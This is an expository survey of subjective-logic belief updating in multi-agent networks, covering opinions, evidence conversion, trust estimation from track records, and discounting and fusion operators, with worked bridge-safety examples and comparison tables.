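# Updating Beliefs from Trusted Sources in Multi-Agent Networks: Discounting, Fusion and What Follows over Time

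## The update rule and the ideas it rests on

An agent in a network, whether a person, a sensor or a program, learns much of what it knows from other agents, some more reliable than others. A belief-update rule specifies how the agent should change its view of a question when others report theirs. In one family of rules, the agent first weakens each report according to how much it trusts the sender, then merges the weakened reports with its existing view.

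Suppose Ann is unsure whether a bridge is safe, and Bob, whom she half trusts, tells her he is fairly sure it is. How far she should move towards Bob's probability seems to depend on why she is unsure. She may know nothing about the bridge, or she may have read a hundred inspection reports, fifty favourable and fifty unfavourable. She would put the probability of safety at 0.5 in either case, but if she has read the reports, Bob's opinion should hardly shift her. The natural rule of moving half way to Bob's probability would give the same result in both cases.

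A single probability cannot represent this difference. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, represent it with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An agent with no evidence holds (0, 0, 1), while one with an infinite amount of perfectly balanced evidence holds (0.5, 0.5, 0), although both would bet at even odds.

People seem to act on the difference in Daniel Ellsberg's urn example. The urn holds 90 balls: 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more probable. Yet most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, the computer scientist Audun Jøsang (2001) represents red as belief 1/3, disbelief 2/3 and no uncertainty, and black as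 belief 0, disbelief 1/3 and uncertainty 2/3. Half of the uncertainty counts towards black, so both colours have probability 1/3. If people break ties in favour of the less uncertain option, both popular choices make sense. Jøsang adopts that tie-break partly because of Ellsberg's findings, so they don't independently confirm it, and he notes that other models of uncertain probability also explain the choices. The example does show that a probability alone leaves out something people care about.

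### Opinions

Jøsang's system, subjective logic, replaces the single probability with an opinion. The question must have a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which is true. An opinion then has these parts:

- a belief mass b(x) for each answer x, which measures the support that the agent's evidence gives to x;
- an uncertainty mass u, which measures how much support is missing;
- a base rate a(x) for each answer, which is the probability the agent would give x before seeing any evidence.

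The belief masses and the uncertainty mass sum to one, and the base rates also sum to one. When there are only two answers, writers often list the opinion as (b, d, u, a), where the disbelief d is the belief mass of the answer "no". *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still presents opinions in this form.

To act, an agent usually needs one number after all. The projected probability supplies it by sharing out the uncertainty mass in proportion to the base rates:

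P(x) = b(x) + a(x)·u

Suppose the bridge could be sound, in need of repair, or unsafe, with base rates of 1/3 each. An inspector with belief masses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 has 0.3 left as uncertainty. Splitting this equally among the three answers adds 0.1 to each belief mass, so the projected probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The base rate matters most when evidence is scarce. If 95% of comparable bridges have proved sound, an agent who knows nothing about this one should start at 0.95 rather than 0.5. Jøsang originally derived the base rate by counting possible states, so two states gave 1/2 each. Later work allows any prior distribution.

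A vacuous opinion is all uncertainty (u = 1), so its projected probability equals the base rate. The opposite extreme is a dogmatic opinion, which has no uncertainty (u = 0) and amounts to an ordinary probability distribution.

Dogmatic opinions cause problems when agents merge their views because they correspond to infinite evidence, which outweighs any finite amount. Škorić and colleagues exclude them for this reason. So does Oliveira (2024), in *Quantitative Models for Social Networks*, who points out that fusion discards every other opinion as soon as one dogmatic opinion is present. Jøsang's objection is more philosophical. He thinks of uncertainty as room for influence, so two agents with no uncertainty cannot reach agreement by merging. He also argues that two people could not both be absolutely certain about a real situation and still disagree.

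### From opinions to evidence counts

Opinions would be rather arbitrary triples if nothing tied them to observations. The tie is an exact conversion. Let r be the amount of evidence for one answer, R the amount for all answers together, and W a constant called the prior weight, usually 2. Then

b = r/(W + R)  and  u = W/(W + R),

and in the other direction, as long as u is not zero,

r = W·b/u.

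Jøsang derives the conversion from the Beta distribution, the standard description of what an observer knows about an unknown chance after counting successes and failures. An observer with base rate a and prior weight W, who has seen r successes in R trials, expects the chance of success to be (r + aW)/(R + W). Jøsang requires the projected probability b + au to equal this value. Equating the terms that contain a gives the formula for u, and equating the remaining terms gives the formula for b. When there are more than two possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta.

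Škorić and colleagues offer a shorter derivation that avoids Beta distributions. They require that belief and disbelief stand in the same ratio as the evidence for and against, that the three masses sum to one, that uncertainty be total when there is no evidence, and that it fall towards zero as evidence grows without limit. They conclude that the denominator must be R plus a positive constant, but R + √R + 1 also satisfies all four conditions. The derivation from the Beta distribution is the better reason to accept the formulas, because it does determine the denominator.

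The prior weight W determines how quickly an agent becomes confident. When the amount of evidence R equals W, uncertainty is one half, so Škorić and colleagues describe W as a soft threshold beyond which evidence starts to support a real opinion. With W = 2, uncertainty falls to 0.2 after 8 pieces of evidence and to 0.02 after 98. With W = 10, the same 8 pieces leave it at about 0.56.

*Opinion Update in a Subjective Logic Model for Social Networks* (Alvim, Knight and Oliveira, 2024) gives the example of an agent considering whether global warming is happening. With no evidence and a base rate of 0.5, the agent starts at a probability of 0.5. After it reads newspapers and scientific studies, its belief is b = 0.6 and its uncertainty is u = 0.4. With W = 2, the evidence behind that opinion is r = 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3. The projected probability is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The evidence formula also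 gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

The table sets this opinion beside some others, all with a base rate of 0.5 and W = 2.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

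The first and last rows represent the two versions of Ann. We can use the row with 8 pieces of evidence in favour and none against for Bob, who is fairly sure. If Ann adopted all of Bob's evidence, the Ann who knew nothing would move from 0.5 to 0.9. The Ann with a hundred reports would have 58 pieces for and 50 against, and would move only to about 0.54.

### Repeatable processes and single facts

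The table contains a second pair with equal probabilities. Three pieces of evidence for and none against give 0.8, and so do seven for and one against. Whether an agent may hold either of these opinions depends on the kind of question.

The literature calls opinions about a repeatable process aleatory and opinions about a one-time event epistemic. Jøsang's (2016) tutorial slides, *Subjective Logic*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether Oswald killed Kennedy. The probability of heads is one half, and someone who has observed many flips can be confident in that figure. Someone might also give a probability of one half that Oswald killed Kennedy, but without confidence.

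When someone tosses a coin to estimate how often it lands heads, both heads and tails add evidence, so fifty of each is strong evidence that the coin is fair. A single fact has no underlying rate to discover, so an investigator with fifty clues for it and fifty against is as uncertain as when she began. Alvim and colleagues therefore require opinions about a single fact to be "uncertainty-maximized", meaning that opposing evidence cancels.

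To do this, the agent keeps its projected probability fixed and turns as much belief mass as possible into uncertainty, until one of the answers has no belief mass left. The greatest uncertainty it can reach is the smallest value of P(x)/a(x) among the answers. Seven pieces of evidence for and one against give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so with base rates of one half the greatest uncertainty is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The opinion becomes b = 0.6, d = 0, u = 0.4, which is the row with three pieces of evidence. Cancelling therefore removes more evidence than subtraction, which would leave six pieces and raise the probability to 0.875. The procedure leaves only three pieces and keeps the probability at 0.8.

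Whether the bridge is safe looks like a single fact, so Ann's fifty favourable reports would cancel her fifty unfavourable ones. She would be left with a vacuous opinion, and Bob could move her as easily as if she had read nothing. Even a split of sixty to forty would shrink to about half a piece of evidence. That may be right for a murder case, where contradictory clues do leave the matter open, but it is less convincing for someone who has studied a question at length and found it finely balanced. A modeller who wants Ann's reading to count would have to pose a repeatable question instead, such as how often the bridge passes inspection.

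Adding up evidence does not cancel evidence for a fact against evidence against it, so a model of single facts needs a cancelling step after each merger. Alvim and colleagues call for opinions in which this cancelling has been done, but their update formula omits the step, which anyone reproducing their results needs to notice.

### The rule

In words, an agent's new opinion is its own current opinion fused with each neighbour's opinion, after the agent has discounted the neighbour's opinion by its trust in that neighbour. Write ω_A(t) for A's opinion after t rounds, and p_AB for A's trust in B, meaning the probability A gives to B being a good source on the question. The symbol ⊗ stands for trust discounting and ⊕ for fusion. For two agents,

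ω_A(t+1) = ω_A(t) ⊕ [p_AB ⊗ ω_B(t)]

and each further neighbour adds another bracket of the same kind:

ω_A(t+1) = ω_A(t) ⊕ [p_AB ⊗ ω_B(t)] ⊕ [p_AC ⊗ ω_C(t)] ⊕ …

The discounting and fusion symbols can each stand for several operations, and the outcome depends heavily on which ones a modeller picks.

Under the simplest choices, half trust cuts Bob's belief mass from 0.8 to 0.4, and the lost belief becomes uncertainty, which rises to 0.6. If fusion adds evidence, an Ann who knows nothing adopts this weakened opinion, and her probability becomes 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. An Ann who has kept her hundred balanced reports, without cancelling them, gains the equivalent of 1.33 pieces of evidence and moves to 0.506. The simple averaging rule would move both Anns to 0.7, half way between 0.5 and Bob's 0.9, so it matches the two-step rule for the ignorant Ann but not for the informed one.

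Alvim and colleagues print a formula for many agents that mistakenly has the agent's own opinion inside the bracket where the neighbour's belongs. Read literally, the formula would have Ann discount her own opinion by her trust in Bob and fuse the result with itself, so Bob's beliefs would never reach her. Their formula for two agents has Bob's opinion in the right place, as does an older formula for many agents in Škorić and colleagues, which combines a user's direct opinion with the discounted opinions of all the others. In his thesis, Oliveira keeps only the two-agent version.

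The model also rests on assumptions that the notation doesn't show. Each agent trusts itself completely. The update uses only current opinions, so an agent keeps no record of who told it what. Trust stays fixed from round to round. It is also a single probability, which makes it a dogmatic opinion about the source, so Ann cannot be unsure how far to trust Bob. This is less dangerous than a dogmatic opinion about the bridge, because trust only scales Bob's opinion and never enters the fusion.

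### Where the rule comes from

The discounting step comes from Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which extended Arthur Dempster's work from the 1960s. In Shafer's theory, a reasoner assigns belief to sets of possibilities. Belief assigned to the full set, which contains every possibility, means "I don't know". To discount a doubtful source, the reasoner scales down each specific belief by the same factor and moves the remainder to the full set. Halving Bob's belief mass is an example.

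The idea of repeating an update across a network comes from a different source, Morris DeGroot's 1974 model. Every agent holds a single number and keeps replacing it with a weighted average of everyone's numbers, using fixed weights. DeGroot gave conditions under which this leads to agreement. His agents cannot express how much evidence lies behind a number, so the model treats the two Anns alike.

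Jøsang combined discounting with a fusion operator that adds evidence, and illustrated the pair with a judge who hears three witnesses. Each witness holds the same claim about the accused with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. The judge highly trusts the first witness, distrusts the second and knows almost nothing about the third. Discounting reduces the belief from the first testimony to 0.81, from the second to 0 and from the third to 0.09. Fusing the three gives the judge a belief of about 0.81, hardly more than the first testimony gives alone.

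The judge hears each witness once. Oliveira (2022), in *Subjective Logic as a Model for Social Networks*, asked what happens when agents keep talking, and argued that the existing operators lack properties an update should have. In 2024, Alvim and colleagues combined discounting and fusion into an explicit rule for repeated exchange and ran it over many rounds. Their paper also extends an earlier model by Alvim, Knight and Frank Valencia in which beliefs are single numbers, as in DeGroot's model. In the 2024 paper, Alvim and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work modelling quantitative uncertainty in social networks. Škorić and colleagues had already applied discounting and fusion iteratively, but to compute settled reputations from a fixed body of ratings rather than to follow opinions as they change in conversation.

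Jøsang allows fusion only between independent opinions and states that no agent's opinion may count more than once. Applying the update rule repeatedly breaks this condition when Ann consults Bob again in the next round and Bob has learned nothing since the last one except what Ann told him.

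## Setting the trust placed in each source

The update rule takes Ann's trust in Bob as given, so she needs a number for it before he tells her anything about the bridge. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, warns against confusing two meanings of trust: how reliable you think something is, and how willing you are to depend on it. Someone who refuses to climb down an old rope in a fire drill may use it in a real fire, even though they think it no more likely to hold. The p in the update rule is trust in the first sense, so Ann's need for an answer shouldn't raise it.

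### Counting right and wrong reports

Jøsang and Bhuiyan, in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, express trust as an opinion that a party is honest and reliable for a particular purpose. Ann can therefore build her trust in Bob from evidence, just as she would build an opinion about a bridge. Suppose she has checked ten of his earlier reports and found 8 right and 2 wrong. With a prior weight of W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5,

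b = 8/12,  d = 2/12,  u = 2/12,

p = 8/12 + 0.5 × 2/12 = 0.75.

Her trust in Bob is 0.75, with an uncertainty of 1/6. This is a little below his raw success rate of 0.8 because the prior weight acts like two extra reports, one right and one wrong. The correction matters most for short records. A single right report gives a trust of 0.67 rather than 1, while 80 right out of 100 gives 0.79. Only the projected probability enters the update rule, but the uncertainty is still useful because it shows how far the next report should move that probability.

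*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) builds this calculation into a rating scheme for online markets. The counts need not be whole numbers. A partly satisfactory sale can add half a point to both the positive and negative counts, and an expensive sale can add more than a cheap one.

Weighting by value gives small sales little credit, so a fraudster can't easily build a good record on them, though friends can still praise each other. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. Bob could try the same thing on Ann by reporting accurately on footbridges until she asks about the bridge he wants to mislead her about.

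The formula gives a wrong report the same weight as a right one. People don't seem to weigh them equally. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* describes trust as slow to build and quick to decay after a deception. Under the formula, 20 right reports give a trust of 0.95, and a first wrong report lowers it only to 0.91. That seems fair for an honest mistake but too mild for a lie, which also casts doubt on the 20 earlier reports.

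### Fading records and missing ones

Bob may have improved or declined since Ann's early checks. Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, reduce the weight of old evidence over time. In every period, they multiply each accumulated count by a longevity factor λ, between 0 and 1, and then add the new evidence.

Fading makes trust respond faster. Suppose a source gives 25 right reports, one per period, and then 25 wrong ones. Without fading, trust in it climbs to 0.96 and returns to 0.5 only after all 25 wrong reports. With λ = 0.9, trust peaks at 0.91 and drops below 0.5 at the seventh wrong report.

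The lower peak is a side effect of the choice of λ, which limits how much trust any source can earn. If one report arrives in each period, the evidence count can't exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ = 0.9. A source that has been right for decades then has the same uncertainty as Bob with his ten reports, and its trust can't rise above 0.92.

The two schemes differ when a source falls silent. Jøsang and Haller's counts shrink in every period, so trust drifts back towards the base rate. After ten silent periods with λ = 0.9, Bob's counts of 8 and 2 would shrink to about 2.8 and 0.7, leaving a trust of 0.69 and an uncertainty of 0.36. Jøsang and Ismail's counts shrink only when new feedback arrives, so a silent source keeps its old record indefinitely. Fading by time seems better when a source's knowledge goes out of date whether or not anyone consults it.

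If Bob has no record, Ann's opinion of him is vacuous and her trust equals the base rate, so it depends entirely on how she chose that rate. Jøsang and Haller suggest using the average score of the whole community, perhaps shifted up or down to make entry easier or harder. This is sensible if newcomers resemble existing members. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks*, mention prejudice, preference and hearsay as sources of base rates. If an agent distrusts a whole group, that group's members start below 0.5, and a member without a record has no evidence to offset this.

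A generous base rate also lets a bad source regain trust by changing its name. A source with 2 right reports and 8 wrong ones has a trust of 0.25, but if it can come back under a new name, it returns to 0.5. Starting every newcomer at 0.25 would remove this gain, but it would also lower the initial trust in honest newcomers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning*, are stricter. Their system chooses which device should carry out a computing task, and it considers only devices that have already worked for at least one other device. This avoids guessing how far to trust a newcomer, but a new device has no way to earn a first record inside the system.

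### Distrust and ignorance

Two sources can have the same trust for different reasons. In the table, W is 2 in every row, and the last column gives the trust after one more correct report.

| Record | Base rate | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Trust | After one more right report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
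| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 right, 8 wrong | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

An update rule that receives only p treats the last two sources the same, but Ann should treat them differently. A single check could double her trust in the stranger, so checking is worth some effort, while the same check would barely raise her trust in the source that has already misled her eight times.

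Ann might even learn from a bad source by believing the opposite of what it says. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is wrong 98 times in 100 is as informative as one that is right 98 times, provided it keeps being wrong. A source that is right half the time gives her no information. Believing the opposite is risky because whether the source stays wrong depends on why it is wrong. An inspector who misreads a gauge may go on misreading it, but a liar who notices that Ann believes the opposite can start telling the truth. Jøsang raises the same difficulty for chains. If Alice distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Eric, Alice might conclude that Eric is trustworthy, but the reasoning soon involves several levels of deception. He suggests that such problems may belong to intelligence analysis. The discounting in the earlier judge example avoids them by turning a distrusted witness's testimony into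 uncertainty.

Some scores never distinguish distrust from ignorance. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) keeps a reliability record for each of several language models that advise a central one. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong answer subtracts the same amount, and older entries count for less. A model with a long, evenly mixed record therefore ends up near zero, where a model with no record starts. This does little harm when the task is to pick the best of a few advisers, but it hides which advisers are worth testing.

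Liu and colleagues count reports that nobody can judge as a separate kind of evidence, and define trust as the share of positive evidence in the total. If Ann had ten further reports from Bob that she couldn't classify, her trust in him would fall from 0.75 to about 0.4, but it would stay the same if she left them out. The lower figure makes sense if Bob is vague on purpose, but it is unfair to him if Ann never learned how things turned out.

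### Reports and recommendations

Bob may tell Ann to ask Carol instead of giving his own view of the bridge. Jøsang distinguishes functional trust, which is trust in a source's own performance, from referral trust, which is trust in its recommendations. In his example, Alice needs a car mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends Eric. Alice has referral trust in Bob, Bob has functional trust in Eric, and from these Alice can derive functional trust in Eric. If Bob knows no mechanic but knows that Claire does, the chain gains a link from Bob to Claire, and every link except the last must still be referral trust.

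Functional trust can't replace the earlier links in a chain. If Alice knows only that Bob repairs cars very well, she has no reason to rely on his praise of Eric, because Bob's repairs don't show how well he judges other mechanics. A chain therefore ends at its first link of functional trust.

The subject of the trust has to match as well. Alice may rely on Bob to babysit, and Bob may rely on Eric to repair his car, but Alice can't infer from this whether to trust Eric with either job. Jøsang requires the purpose of the last link to fall within the purpose of every earlier one. If Alice trusts Bob's referrals for car repair in general, she can use his advice on who can change a wheel, but trusting his referrals only for wheels wouldn't cover his advice on engines.

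The two kinds of trust need separate records. Bob's 8 right and 2 wrong reports give Ann a functional trust of 0.75. If only one of four experts he recommended proved reliable, her referral trust in him is 2/6, or 0.33. Jøsang and Ismail merge the two. Their rating centre weights each trader's feedback about others by the trader's own reputation, which assumes that a reliable seller also judges rivals fairly. Jøsang accepts that practical systems may have to merge them because the data to separate them may not exist.

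The update rule also merges the two kinds of trust, though less visibly. In the first round, Bob's opinion about the bridge may rest on his own observations, so functional trust is the right kind. Once he has fused in what Carol told him, his opinion also depends on how well he judges Carol, but Ann still applies the same p_AB to all of it.

### Accuracy, credentials and confidence

A track record measures accuracy directly, but agents can only build one if somebody eventually learns the truth. Feng and colleagues take the track record from a benchmark that marks every answer, and their system improved as it received more marks. But Ann may never find out whether a bridge that stayed up was safe. Agents without such feedback often judge a source by how well it agrees with their own views, which is not the same as accuracy.

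A track record also assumes that the next question resembles the old ones. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues represent each question as a vector φ of length one. The score of an adviser on a new question is then a sum over its past answers i:

score = Σ (fading weight) × (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × (φ · φᵢ)²

The last factor is 1 when the old question points in the same direction as the new one and 0 when the two are unrelated. On the full set of tasks from outside the training domains, choosing an adviser by this score, before seeing any answers, beat both majority voting and always using the best single adviser. Dividing a source's record by topic leaves less evidence for each topic. If only two of Bob's ten reports concerned bridges and both were right, Ann's trust in him is still 0.75, but her uncertainty is 0.5 instead of 1/6.

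Stated competence, such as a qualification or a job title, can guide trust when a source has no record. Relying on it assumes that the credential is genuine, covers the question and belongs to someone honest. The survey of trust models cites a standard psychological account in which trustworthiness consists of competence, benevolence and integrity. A credential is mainly evidence of competence, and an engineer who works for the bridge's builder may be highly qualified but still have a reason to mislead. A credential naturally belongs in the base rate. If Ann starts qualified engineers at 0.8 and one of them then gives 2 right and 8 wrong reports, her trust in that engineer falls to 0.3, close to the 0.25 she would have reached from a neutral start.

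Self-reported confidence is the weakest of the three, because it assumes that the source knows how reliable it is. Using it also counts confidence twice, since a source's confidence already appears in its opinion as low uncertainty. Suppose Bob reports a belief of 0.8 with uncertainty 0.2, and Carol reports a belief of 0.4 with uncertainty 0.6. If Ann trusts them equally, Bob's discounted belief is twice Carol's. If she instead sets her trust in each to one minus their uncertainty, the discounted beliefs are 0.64 and 0.16, so Bob's is four times Carol's.

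Confidence can also distort a track record. Ann might score Bob by the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and Bob honestly reports 0.7, he scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. If he claims the event is certain, he averages 0.7, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, argue that a confident but invented explanation can be more persuasive than a short correct answer when the listener can't check either. They gave language models two advisers, one of whom had been right in five earlier rounds and the other wrong. After training the models in this setting, they swapped the advisers' roles. When the advisers showed their reasoning, the swap changed accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse,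 so the models were evidently judging the current answers. When both advisers were wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to between 20% and 49%.

Current methods go well beyond counting. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* sorts them into ten families, including Bayesian models, game theory, graph neural networks and blockchain ledgers, and describes a shift over the past decade from explicit formulas to models that learn from data. Many of the learned models predict which users will trust which others, often from existing trust links. These predictions are useful for recommending friends, but the update rule needs p, the probability that a source is good. A model could correctly predict that most people trust a charming fraud, and Ann would be wrong to use its output as her p for him.

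## Discounting a neighbour's opinion

Once Ann has decided how far she trusts Bob, she can weaken his opinion to match. The standard operator multiplies each of his belief masses by her trust p and turns the remainder into uncertainty:

b′(x) = p·b(x)  and  u′ = 1 − p(1 − u).

With p = 0.5, Bob's b = 0.8 and u = 0.2 become the b = 0.4 and u = 0.6 seen earlier. Alvim and colleagues also use this example. Full trust would leave Bob's opinion unchanged, and no trust would leave Ann with a vacuous opinion.

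Putting the new masses into the formula for projected probability gives

P′(x) = p·P(x) + (1 − p)·a(x),

so discounting moves Bob's probability towards the base rate, in this case from 0.9 to 0.7. Ordinary probability theory gives the same answer if Bob is either a good source, whose probability Ann should adopt, or a useless one, who should leave her at the base rate.

This formula uses Bob's base rate, which can have odd results. In an example from *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015), Alice's trust in Bob is 0.5. Bob gives a statement a probability of 0.5, starting from a base rate of 0.25, and Alice ends up at 0.375. She halves the weight of his evidence but adopts his base rate in full, which seems hard to justify when she only half trusts him. With a base rate of her own of 0.75, she would have reached 0.675. This problem does not arise when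 everyone shares a base rate, as Ann and Bob do at 0.5.

### Which part of trust to use

Ann's trust in Bob may itself be an opinion, with belief b_T, disbelief d_T, uncertainty u_T and base rate a_T. She then has to decide what to do with the disbelief and the uncertainty. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* (Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, 2006) describes three operators that handle the two differently.

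The belief-only operator sets p = b_T, so distrust and ignorance both become uncertainty. If Ann's trust in a source is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the source reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), she derives (0.08, 0.01, 0.91). *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* still presents this as the discounting operator of subjective logic. Distrust of a source never becomes disbelief in what it reports. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) relies on a property of this kind inside neural networks, where it discounts the trust in each input by the trust in the learned weight that multiplies it. A weight learned from bad labels then makes the system less sure of a prediction, but doesn't count as evidence that the prediction rests on bad inputs.

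The belief-only operator gives strangers no influence, which can be too cautious. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope imagine a traveller who arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person she meets to recommend a car mechanic. She has no evidence about this person but good reason to expect honest advice. The base-rate-sensitive operator allows for this by using the projected probability of trust, p = b_T + a_T·u_T.

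Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller use the same formula but call it "uncertainty-favouring", which was the 2006 paper's name for the belief-only operator. Anyone reproducing a result therefore needs to check the formula as well as the name. The choice of operator makes no difference in Alvim and colleagues' model, because trust has no uncertainty and b_T equals p.

The base-rate-sensitive operator can make an agent overconfident. If the traveller expects 99% of citizens to be honest and the stranger recommends a mechanic with complete certainty, she derives a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of only 0.01, although she has never checked anything the stranger said. Long chains of recommendations could make this worse, so Jøsang and colleagues suggest using the operator only for the last recommendation in a chain.

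The opposite-belief operator treats a distrusted source as one that consistently reports the reverse of the truth:

b′ = b_T·b + d_T·d,  d′ = b_T·d + d_T·b,  u′ = u_T + (b_T + d_T)·u.

Its authors compare it to the principle that your enemy's enemy is your friend, and recommend it only where the situation makes that plausible.

The table shows the probability of safety that Ann would derive from Bob's report of 0.9 under each operator, depending on his record.

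| Bob's record | Belief-only | Base-rate-sensitive | Opposite-belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 right, 8 wrong | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A source with an evenly mixed record gives Ann no information, yet the belief-only and base-rate-sensitive operators both move her from 0.5 to 0.7. They treat p as the chance that Bob knows the answer, but his record measures how often he is right, and people who don't know the answer to a yes-or-no question still guess correctly about half the time. If Bob knows the answer with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin, he is right with probability q + (1 − q)/2. If Ann's trust of 0.75 comes from counting his right answers, then q = 0.5, and she should discount by 0.5. In general, she should discount by 2p − 1, as long as p is at least one half.

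The opposite-belief operator makes this correction to the probability automatically, but it overstates how much Ann has learned. With the evenly mixed record, it gives her an uncertainty of only 0.22, as if she had between three and four pieces of evidence on each side, when she should have none.

The same ambiguity lies behind a disagreement about what a discounting operator should do. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) sets three requirements. If a source reports something with absolute certainty, the listener's opinion of the report should equal her opinion of the source. If the source is completely uncertain, the listener should be too. Her belief in the report should never exceed her belief in the source.

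The standard operator fails the requirement about fully certain reports. With a trust of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), a fully certain "yes" produces (0.6, 0, 0.4), because the operator turns disbelief in the source into uncertainty. The opposite-belief operator gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), as required, but it can break the rule that belief in a report must not exceed belief in its source. The requirement is reasonable if an unreliable source gives wrong answers, since a wrong "yes" means "no", but if its answers are meaningless, distrust of the source is no reason to disbelieve the report.

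Cerutti and colleagues designed a family of operators that treat opinions as points in a triangle and meet all three requirements. In their experiments, these operators usually produced opinions closer to the truth in the triangle than the standard operator did. But their expected probabilities were almost equivalent to the standard operator's, and significantly more accurate in only one case, so an agent that acts on probabilities would gain little from switching.

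### The limit on evidence

The standard operator is easy to state in belief masses but behaves less simply in terms of evidence. Suppose Bob has r pieces of evidence for an answer and R in total. With the evidence formulas for b and u, his discounted opinion is

b′ = p·r/(W + R)  and  u′ = (W + (1 − p)R)/(W + R).

Converting back with r′ = W·b′/u′ gives

r′ = p·W·r / (W + (1 − p)R).

For Bob's 8 favourable pieces of evidence, with p = 0.5 and W = 2, this gives 0.5 × 2 × 8/(2 + 4) ≈ 1.33, as before.

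Half trust has therefore removed five sixths of Bob's evidence. It would remove an even larger share if he had more. As R grows, the total that gets through approaches

p·W/(1 − p),

which is 2 pieces at p = 0.5 and 18 at p = 0.9. Only at p = 1 is there no limit. The reason is that the uncertainty can never fall below 1 − p, however certain Bob is, and an opinion with that much uncertainty can hold only so much evidence.

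With the belief-only operator, the limit is W times the number of Bob's right reports, divided by the number of his wrong reports plus W. For 8 right and 2 wrong, that is 4 pieces of evidence. If he has never been wrong, the limit is the number of right reports Ann has checked, so after ten successful checks he can contribute at most ten pieces of evidence about the bridge, even if he has inspected it a thousand times. Škorić and colleagues noticed this effect, but a mistake in converting uncertainty into evidence led them to put the limit at a quarter of Ann's evidence about Bob instead of the full amount.

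### Multiplying the evidence instead

Škorić and colleagues object that the standard operator has no natural interpretation in terms of evidence. The share of Bob's evidence that remains after discounting depends on how much he has, as well as on Ann's trust in him. The amount that remains even seems to be limited by her evidence about Bob rather than by his evidence about the bridge.

They also show that the operator doesn't fit well with fusion by adding evidence. In their example, Bob tests on Monday and Tuesday whether chocolate has medicinal qualities. He forms independent opinions of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and Alice's trust in him is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If she discounts each day's opinion and then fuses the results, her uncertainty is 0.345. If Bob fuses his opinions first and she discounts the result, it is 0.449. Bob's experiments are the same in both cases, but Alice ends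 up with about 3.8 pieces of evidence in the first and 2.5 in the second.

The limit on evidence applies to each report, so a source can avoid it by splitting its evidence into small portions. If Ann half trusts Bob, his 8 favourable inspections give her 1.33 pieces of evidence if he reports them together, 2 if he reports them in two batches of four, and 3.2 if he reports them one at a time. A thousand favourable inspections would give her just under 2 pieces if he reported them together and 400 if he reported them separately.

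The replacement proposed by Škorić and colleagues multiplies the evidence itself. Ann chooses a factor g between 0 and 1 according to her trust, and every piece of Bob's evidence counts for g of a piece:

r′ = g·r.

In belief masses, this becomes

b′ = g·b / (g(1 − u) + u)  and  u′ = u / (g(1 − u) + u).

The choice of g is left open. It could be the belief part of trust, the square root of that belief, or the projected probability p, which gives even strangers some trust. If g = p and p is 0.5, Bob's 8 pieces of evidence count as 4, and Ann derives a belief of 0.67, an uncertainty of 0.33 and a probability of 0.83.

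The table compares how much evidence reaches Ann under the two methods, with g = p.

| Bob's evidence | Standard, p = 0.5 | Standard, p = 0.9 | Evidence-based, p = 0.5 | Evidence-based, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.33 | 5.14 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 98 | 1.92 | 14.9 | 49 | 88.2 |
| 998 | 1.99 | 17.6 | 499 | 898.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 18 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

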